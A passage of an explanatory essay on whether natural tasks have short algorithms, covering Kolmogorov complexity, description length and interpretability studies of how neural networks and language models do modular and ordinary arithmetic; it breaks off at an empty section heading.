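# Do natural tasks have short algorithms, or only long lists of rules and exceptions?

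## The question and how the length of a solution is measured

Computer scientists measure how complicated a task is by the length of the shortest procedure that performs it. Some tasks that people and machines learn can be performed by a procedure that fits on one line. Nobody has written a short procedure for others, such as understanding a sentence or recognising a dog in a photograph, and researchers disagree about whether one exists.

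Adding hours on a clock has a one-line solution: add the two numbers, and subtract twelve if the total is more than twelve. Ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. The same rule works for a clock with 113 hours if twelve is replaced by 113. The world's nearly two hundred capitals, by contrast, mostly have to be learned one by one. Nobody could work out from the name Burkina Faso that its capital is Ouagadougou. A few capitals follow a pattern (Luxembourg, Singapore and Djibouti share their names with their capitals, while Mexico, Panama and Kuwait add "City"), but these patterns cover only a handful of countries and give the wrong answer for the rest.

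Are natural tasks, the ones that come from the world rather than from a mathematician's definition, more like the clock or more like the capitals? Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, suggested that computers could not yet see or use language as people do because "the programs would be too long". Computers now do both, using neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. We would expect this if Chaitin was right about the length, but also if a short program exists and nobody has found it.

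### Rules, exceptions and the long tail

The target is what a learner has to reproduce. It may be an input-output relation, such as the sum of two numbers on a clock, or a probability distribution, such as the chance of each possible next word given the words so far. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. It is compact if it covers all or nearly all inputs and its description is far shorter than a table of its answers. A heuristic is a narrower rule that applies to some inputs and shifts the answer in a direction that is often right. For example, "a word ending in -ly is probably an adverb" is a heuristic. Inputs on which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as "family" and "friendly", are exceptions.

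A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no single procedure organising them. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use the phrase. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* treats a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, and proposes that a bag of them is a useful model of how neural networks compute. This hypothesis is about networks, and a network could be a bag of heuristics even where the target has a one-line rule.

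Exceptions are often common as a group even when each one is rare, so they can matter a great deal. A distribution has a long tail when many rare cases together make up a large share of the whole. Word frequencies are the standard example. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If a million items followed the law exactly, the thousand most common would account for 52% of all occurrences and the other 999,000 for 48%, although the rarest item would appear only once in about 14 million occurrences.

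The learner in most of the cases that follow is a neural network, a program made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The output goes to further neurons until the last ones produce an answer. The weights, with a few added constants, are the network's parameters, and training sets them automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples and computes the training loss, a number that is higher the worse the answers are. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions the network may perform the task very well, but its makers have only a long list of parameters and no written rule.

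### Counting the bits

The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a fixed general-purpose computer U print the string x and halt. The definition sets no limit on the program's running time. It also applies to tasks, because a table of answers can be written as a string by listing its entries in order. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though for short strings this constant can dominate K.

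Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. A good code can compress it to roughly 7,200 bits but no further, so it is compressible but has no short description. Natural tasks could easily be like the third sequence, with many regularities that each shorten the description somewhat but no rule that removes nearly all of its length.

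Kolmogorov complexity demands that every bit come out right in a single program. The minimum description length principle (MDL) splits the bill in two. Given data D, it selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data with the hypothesis already in hand. If H assigns probabilities, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so the data cost more bits the less probable H made them. For a network that outputs probabilities, L(D|H) is usually just the training loss, summed over the examples and counted in bits.

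Measuring the description length of the network itself is harder. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a two-part code for a network also requires rounding the parameters to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the length of the model and its fit to the data. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of a network's description length, and researchers have to estimate that length by other means.

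### A worked example

Take the clock with 113 hours and number them 0 to 112. Mathematicians call addition on such a clock addition modulo 113. The full table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and costs log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, which brings the table to about 87,000 bits. Two lines of Python print the same table in fewer than sixty characters, or under 500 bits. (The Python interpreter is extra, but it belongs to the constant and serves every other program too.)

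Suppose someone overwrites 5% of the entries, 638 of them, with arbitrary wrong numbers. The program now needs a list of corrections to print the table. Identifying the changed entries takes about 3,650 bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them, and giving their new values takes about 4,340 more. The list is therefore about 8,000 bits long. Adding the few hundred bits for the rule still gives a total less than a tenth the length of the plain table.

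In the last case, every entry is filled at random. The addition rule then gets only about one entry in 113 right, by luck, and the list of corrections is as long as the table. Chaitin gives a counting argument that a cleverer rule would almost certainly do no better. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 100 of the table's 87,000 bits is therefore less than one in 10³⁰.

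### Accuracy against length

A description can leave out some of the corrections and get those cases wrong. The curve of accuracy against description length shows the share of cases that the best available description of each length, measured in bits, gets right. For the table with 5% of its entries changed, the curve jumps to 95% before 500 bits. It then rises slowly, at about 12.5 bits per exception, and reaches 100% near 8,500 bits. For the random table, the curve never jumps, and even 90% accuracy takes more than 70,000 bits.

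A list of unrelated facts whose popularity follows Zipf's law gives another shape. With the million items from before, the top thousand cover 52% of occurrences, the top ten thousand 68% and the top hundred thousand 84%. Making the list ten times as long adds 16 points of coverage each time.

A task can therefore have a short rule for 90% of cases and no short rule for the rest. Whether such a task has a short solution depends on the accuracy required.

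Kolmogorov gave the curve an exact form, now known as the structure function. For an object x and a budget of k bits, h_x(k) is the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and that a program of at most k bits can specify. This is the number of bits still needed to pick x out of the set. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* says the function determines the best-fitting model at every level of model complexity, even if the process that produced the data is not among the models considered.

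For the altered table, a budget of about 500 bits is enough to specify "all tables that differ from addition modulo 113 in exactly 638 places", which brings h_x down to about 8,000 bits. Beyond that, each extra bit in the model lowers h_x by only one bit. This indicates that what remains is a bare list, because an extra bit would lower h_x by more than one bit if there were structure left to exploit.

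### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that vision or language "has no simple solution" may mean any of these:

- No short exact solution exists.
- No short solution exists even as a good approximation.
- No short solution exists that runs fast enough to be of use.
- A short, fast solution exists, but the learner has not found it.

The claims differ in strength, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. If no short approximation exists, then no short exact solution exists either. The converse is false. The table with 5% of its entries changed almost certainly has no exact description much shorter than 8,000 bits, but one line of code gets 95% of it right. Similarly, a long list of exceptions to the rules of English is evidence against a short exact grammar, but it doesn't by itself show how much of English a short grammar could get right.

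Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. If these generators work as cryptographers believe, no feasible computation can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance without the seed. The string then has a short description, but that description is useless to a predictor limited to a fixed amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for such predictors called epiplexity, which is the length of the best model of the data among models that run within a time limit.

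A learner's solution can be much longer than the task requires. For example, a network that has memorised all 12,769 sums on the 113-hour clock has a long solution to a task that has a very short one. Someone who inspected the network would find thousands of narrow rules, but would be wrong to conclude that modular addition itself is a bag of heuristics. Inspecting a network shows how that network does the task. To infer what the task requires, we need a further premise, such as that training would have found a shorter solution if one existed.

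### Why only upper bounds are available

Any working solution, such as a program or a proof, sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and a later solution may lower that bound. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, shrank from about 17 million lines at its release to about 76,000 five days later, with identical theorem statements.

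Lower bounds on program length are harder to establish than upper bounds. Chaitin recalls a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s, where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They knew that failing to beat a record, however long it stood, did not prove that nobody could, and they never found even a way to begin such a proof. Chaitin later showed that no such proof exists for programs beyond a certain length.

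Suppose a formal system of mathematics proves no false statements, and a program searches through all its proofs in order until it finds one showing that some particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. The program then prints that string and halts. It needs only a fixed proof-checking routine of c bits and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write down. Once L is large enough, log₂ L + c is less than L. If the program halted, it would therefore have used fewer than L bits to print a string that provably needs more than L. This is a contradiction, so the program never halts, and the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

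The barrier is surprisingly low. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) reports that Chaitin put it at no more than N + 2,359 bits for one version of the programming language LISP, where N is the number of bits needed to encode the axioms. A programmer Baez consulted guessed a few thousand bytes for a more ordinary language. The random table of 87,000 bits is nearly 11,000 bytes long. If that guess is about right, nobody could prove, for any particular random table, that it needs close to its full length, even though almost all of them do.

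Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, held that proving a particular n-bit string random takes about n bits of axioms, which suggests that stronger axioms raise the barrier and that its height measures a theory's power. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, rejects the idea that the height measures power. He shows that it depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and that for any given theory a contrived numbering brings it down to zero. On either reading, every theory has a barrier however strong its axioms, and the question about natural tasks requires only that the barrier exists.

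The notion is still useful because, as *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues, it gives exact meaning to intuitions such as "most strings have no pattern", even though nobody can compute K for most strings. We can also have evidence that a particular string has no short description, despite Chaitin's theorem. Someone who watched a random table being generated by dice has excellent grounds for thinking that it has no short description, because the counting argument applies to whatever the dice produce. Nobody has such grounds for English or photographs of dogs, so the case that their shortest descriptions are long has to rest on failed searches for shorter ones and on what is known about where the exceptions come from.

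Grünwald recommends using a narrower language than general-purpose programs, such as polynomials, so that the length of the shortest description can always be computed. One can then prove that no short description exists, but only in that language, and every such language will miss some regularities. For example, as far as anyone knows, a code based on digit frequencies does not shorten the decimal expansion of π, yet a short program can print any number of its digits.

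## Modular addition and other group operations

Two lines of Python can add numbers modulo 113, but a network is trained on examples rather than given this code, so it could memorise the sums. Researchers have analysed many networks trained on this task and found that a good number of them use a short, exact method, though not the one people use.

### How symmetry shortens the table

The numbers on a clock form a group under addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set and meets three conditions: moving the brackets in a longer combination doesn't change the result, one element (the identity) leaves every other unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. On the 113-hour clock, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 5 is 108. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called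 S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second leaves a clock sum unchanged. Each row of the table is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row is enough to fill in the whole table. More generally, according to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), an arbitrary function of two numbers on a clock with p hours takes p² values to specify, while the functions that depend only on the sum and average to zero form a space of p − 1 dimensions. For p = 113, these counts are 12,769 and 112.

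A representation turns a group's operation into multiplication of matrices, which are square grids of numbers that describe rotations and similar transformations. It assigns each element g an invertible matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab stands for a combined with b. One formula then replaces the whole table. For a clock with p hours, ρ(a) can be a rotation through the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns completed as a runs once round the clock. Frequencies k and p − k are mirror images, so there are 56 different nonzero frequencies when p = 113.

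### The trigonometric solution

Write w for 2πk/p. The first step replaces a with the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and does the same for b. The second step applies the angle-sum identities:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Nothing has to check whether the sum has passed p, because p hours make a whole number of turns. The third step gives every candidate answer c a score:

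cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

The last step adds up these scores over a few frequencies,

S(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

and picks the c with the highest total.

For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. With the single frequency k = 1, the correct answer c = 2 scores cos(2π) = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos(2π/7), about 0.62, and the remaining candidates score −0.22 or −0.90, so one frequency is enough to identify the correct answer here.

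At p = 113, the neighbours of the right answer score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the right answer. Choosing another k only changes which wrong answers come close, because 113 is prime and any other frequency gives the same scores in a different order. A network exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, so it would have to multiply the single-frequency scores by about 4,500 to make the right answer a thousand times as probable as the next most probable answer.

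Using several frequencies together solves this, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. With equal weight on all five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so multiplying the scores by three is enough.

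### From memorising to generalising

The experiments that led to this discovery were meant to study when networks generalise beyond their training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used tables of operations on abstract symbols because such tables are small and exact. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which process a sequence of symbols and use attention layers to move information between positions. Each network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. The networks were trained on part of a table and had to fill in the rest. They received every number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

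A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues named this late jump "grokking". They also found that weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other adjustments to training.

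Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 for 40,000 passes through the data. It fitted the training sums early and generalised after about 10,000 passes. They then broke the network's internal quantities down into waves. The embedding, the list of numbers that the network stores for each symbol, contained significant waves at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The sum S(c) over those five, with fitted weights, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

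A good fit alone would not show that the network relies on these waves, so the researchers ran ablations, which switch off part of a network to see what depends on it. Removing the five frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance. Removing everything else cut the error on unseen sums by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

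This network has roughly 226,000 parameters, many more than the table has entries, but its algorithm has a far shorter description. Naming five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits. The network also had to learn which number each symbol represents, and specifying an order for the 113 symbols takes about 610 bits. Even with the formula included, the total is a tiny fraction of the table's 87,000 bits.

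The same analysis showed that the jump was less sudden than it looked. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism grew, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low because the memorised answers interfered. Weight decay then removed them, and accuracy rose sharply. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes an explanation of grokking in which a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete, and weight decay determines the outcome because the two differ in efficiency. This resembles the minimum description length principle, although weight decay penalises large parameters, not long descriptions.

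### Clocks, pizzas and a common algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always find this method, which they call the clock. They trained transformers on sums modulo 59 and found a second method, the pizza, in networks whose attention was fixed in advance. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which is awkward for a network without adjustable attention. The pizza averages the two points on the circle instead. Their midpoint is

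cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

so it lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite. Taking absolute values removes the ambiguity and doubles the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary neurons can do this easily. The resulting score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c), which is the clock's score with an extra factor in front.

That factor weakens the method when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle and every candidate scores near zero. The network made up for this with several circles, which fail on different pairs. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

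Many of the networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums, only 34% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The test for circularity was strict, but some of the other embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the workings of those networks for later study, so this evidence doesn't show whether they add by a short method.

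McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variety is mostly superficial. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large clock into smaller ones. If a sum on a 91-hour clock leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10, because no other hour fits both. The hours that share a remainder form a coset. A 113-hour clock can't be broken into smaller ones because 113 is prime, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a set of answers that sit close together once the hours are arranged by that frequency. They call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits all the frequencies.

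They trained networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, on a wide range of moduli. In the first layer, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* described nearly every neuron's input well. In networks without attention, they could replace the neurons in every layer with such waves and keep perfect accuracy. Many of the non-circular networks may also use waves, because an embedding can look irregular even when the neurons it feeds do not.

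The account also predicts how the solution grows with p. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. By their bound, 4 frequencies on a 113-hour clock, or 12 on a million-hour clock, are enough to give at least even odds that the right answer leads every wrong one by a tenth of its own score. Twelve frequencies fit into fewer than 230 bits, while the table for the million-hour clock has a trillion entries. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically in trained networks, except in those with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned all of the roughly p/2 frequencies available. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding makes this difference.

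Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and the pizza network, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. They conclude that the pure clock does not arise in practice. This concerns the first layer of neurons, and in deeper transformers McCracken and colleagues found the clock's product terms in later layers.

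*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network learns to the random values from which its training starts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network can add correctly without training. If one writes waves with random offsets directly into a two-layer network, the probability that it adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

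A single formula generates all the neurons in these networks, with only a frequency and two offsets varying between them. Individually, the neurons look like a bag of heuristics, because each responds to wrong answers as well as the right one, and the output adds its contribution to those of hundreds of others.

### Multiplying permutations

Permutations of five objects, which form the group S₅, are a harder test than modular addition because the order of the two operands matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on the 14,400 products in S₅. They proposed that the networks store a representation matrix ρ(g) for each permutation g, multiply the matrices for a and b, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. This trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition it equals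 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the trigonometric solution is a special case.

In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix of the larger representation made the network perform worse than guessing. They found the same general method for all seven groups, though which representations the networks used varied between training runs.

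Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up to train 128 networks on S₅ and came to a different conclusion. They saw neurons whose inputs took a few fixed values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, the 24 permutations that put item 1 in position 5 form a coset. A typical neuron of this type fires only when a particular item is certainly not in a particular position, and the 25 combinations of item and position together identify the product. They saw no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd.

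Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for representations fits cosets equally well, because a function that is constant on cosets also concentrates on a few representations. One of their experiments supports cosets more directly. If a neuron detects whether its two inputs cancel out, then replacing negative totals with zero, as is usual, discards half of the useful signal. They used the absolute value instead, which keeps the whole signal. Accuracy remained perfect and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation account does not predict this improvement.

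*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both sides had missed. The networks' weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the main representation of S₅, there are five of these vectors, one for each object. Representations and cosets therefore partly describe the same structure. This explanation was exact enough to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, while the earlier ones gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, the new explanation may still be incomplete.

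All three accounts are short, so the dispute doesn't undermine the claim that these networks found compact solutions. But it is discouraging for harder cases, because researchers disagreed for more than a year about what a single hidden layer was doing, even though they knew the target exactly and could test every input.

### Short rules that training missed

Power and colleagues also tried operations that are not group operations. Their networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. In Python this rule is only about ten characters longer than addition, so the networks failed to learn a rule that can be written briefly. Training was limited to 100,000 steps, and a longer run or another network might have succeeded. Yet the networks did learn a rule that is no shorter to write than the polynomial: divide x by y when y is odd, and subtract y from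 x when y is even.

Description length is therefore a poor guide to what these networks learn. Symmetry seems to be a better guide, since operations that give the same result when x and y are swapped tended to need less data than similar operations that do not. The failure on the cubic rule also counts against the premise that training would have found a short solution if one existed.

In the successful cases, researchers chose the target because they already knew a compact solution, trained the network on a large part of a noise-free table, and tuned weight decay and network size until it generalised. These experiments show that training can find a compact algorithm when the target has one, but they give no estimate of how many other targets have one.

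Two studies from 2026 examine models trained on more than a plain addition table. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron that almost perfectly matches the known circuit inside a model trained on a task that combines several arithmetic steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products of sines and cosines in an image generator that receives pictures of two operands and has to draw their sum. In both cases, the researchers had built modular addition into the task.

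## Integer arithmetic in language models

Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, does not wrap around. Schoolchildren learn a short method for it. They add the digits in the rightmost column, write down the last digit of the total, carry the rest to the next column and repeat. They need to memorise only the hundred sums of two single digits, and the method works for numbers of any length. By comparison, a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 299 has 90,000 entries and takes about 830,000 bits.

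A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a number. Given "226 − 68 =", the model can produce the answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any working. Researchers who have looked inside models doing this have mostly found something other than the method taught in school, though they disagree about how organised the models' computation is.

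### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B add, subtract, multiply and divide. The problems used numbers from 0 to 300 and had answers that fit into a single token. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, while GPT-J got only 23% of additions right. The researchers wanted to find out how the models reach correct answers, so for each model, they mainly analysed the problems it solved.

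They first looked for the parts of the model that matter by running it on one problem, replacing one component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. Layers of neurons in the second half of the model then raise the score of the right answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with its average over all problems, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

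For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers were enough, or about 3,200 in total. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Others respond to digit patterns, such as a 6 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers, which give 0 when subtracted. A program compared the problems that most strongly activated each neuron with the problems that fit each candidate heuristic, and assigned the heuristic if at least 60% of them matched. It assigned at least one heuristic to 91% of the neurons.

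These labels describe the neurons only roughly, because there were hundreds of candidate rules and a 60% match allows many exceptions. Two ablation experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. In the second, they took a single problem and switched off neurons labeled with rules that applied to its numbers and answer. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

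Llama3-8B's errors do not seem to come from a shortage of rules. In a sample of 50 solved and 50 failed problems, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed problems on average, but their combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly smaller than for the solved ones.

Nikankin and colleagues examined public copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The final model's heuristics accumulated gradually. At each stage, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristics' contribution to accuracy, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They therefore saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm, or that a new mechanism took over late in training, as Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition.

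The school method is harder for these models to use because they read numbers such as 226 as a single token, with nothing to mark the separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. However, *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read three digits as one token.

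### Waves, helices and parallel paths

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a more orderly mechanism. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a model trained on general text, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then broke the scores it gave to candidate answers into waves along the number line. For 15 + 93, a slow wave raises the scores of all numbers of about the right size. Fast waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers raise the scores of numbers that have the right remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The five strongest waves added together were enough to identify 108 as the answer.

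Filtering out some of the waves produced the expected errors. Removing slow waves from the layers of neurons lowered accuracy to 36%, and the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing fast waves from the attention layers lowered accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

The fast waves came from the earlier training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, it developed no fast waves and got only 94.4% of answers right. Its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller network trained only on sums got 54% right, but it got 100% right when they gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on general text.

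Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had examined, along with Llama3.1-8B. On sums of numbers below 100, with fuller instructions, GPT-J got 80.5% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the model's representation of a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the shape a helix because the point moves along a line while circling it as *a* increases. Removing the helix from the representation of one number harmed addition about as much as removing the whole representation.

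In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock method known from modular addition, but they could not isolate the computation that combines the two helices, so their evidence is stronger on how the model represents numbers than on how it adds them.

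In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. One component on the last-digit path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. This rule is narrow, but it is also part of the addition table that schoolchildren memorise.

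Together, the two paths can determine the sum. For 36 + 59, if the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. If the estimate is too high or too low, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's addition errors and all of GPT-4's were of this kind.

### When narrow rules form a short code

A list of narrow rules can itself be a short algorithm. For example, three rules can single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. The first adds a point to every number from 150 to 179, the second to every number that ends in 8, and the third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158 satisfies the third, so it is the only number that scores three points.

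By the Chinese remainder theorem, the pair of remainders repeats only every 30 numbers, so the same scheme works for every block of 30. It needs 34 blocks and 13 remainders, or 47 rules, to cover all answers from 0 to 999. One formula generates them all. If n is the right answer, c is a candidate and each bracket is worth 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, the score is

S(c) = [c is in the same block as n] + [c ≡ n mod 10] + [c ≡ n mod 3].

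Clock arithmetic gives the remainders of the answer n from those of the two numbers. For example, the last digit of 226 − 68 is 6 − 8 on a ten-hour clock, which is 8.

A network using this residue code would have one neuron for a range and others for remainders. Switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a problem would ruin the answer, and switching off others would do little. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues would therefore give much the same results whether the neurons implemented a residue code or unrelated rules. Their experiments show that narrow rules produce the answers, but leave open whether a shorter algorithm generates those rules.

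The hard part of the code is finding the block, because telling 179 from 180 takes a precise estimate of the answer. Overlapping ranges help, since a number at the edge of one range can lie in the middle of another. The models also seem to use remainders from division by 3 less than this example does. The strongest waves have periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the last digit determines the remainders for 2 and 5. The other rules then have to narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers instead of thirty.

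If naming a rule and its strength takes 20 bits, then 3,200 unrelated rules take 64,000 bits, while a program for the residue code would need only a few hundred. To tell the two apart, one can replace the neurons with a formula and measure how much accuracy remains. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, approximating each neuron's input with waves of the four helix periods. The approximation kept about 75% of the performance the same neurons gave with their real inputs. But the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 in total, whereas neurons in the modular addition networks differed only in a frequency and two offsets. The neurons in GPT-J have a common form, but nobody has yet reduced them to a short description.

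Later work suggests that the answer varies between models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that use waves to compute sums. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) swapped parts of a model's internal state between problems to see which parts changed the answer. Swapping only the wave-like parts had 84% of the effect of swapping everything relevant in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B.

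The waves are very common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared eight models from three families and found the same 63 dominant frequencies in all of them. It also found that models with more precise waves calculate more accurately. However, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns that models with similar waves can differ fundamentally in how their number representations work, so finding waves in a model doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

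### Carries, units and changes of wording

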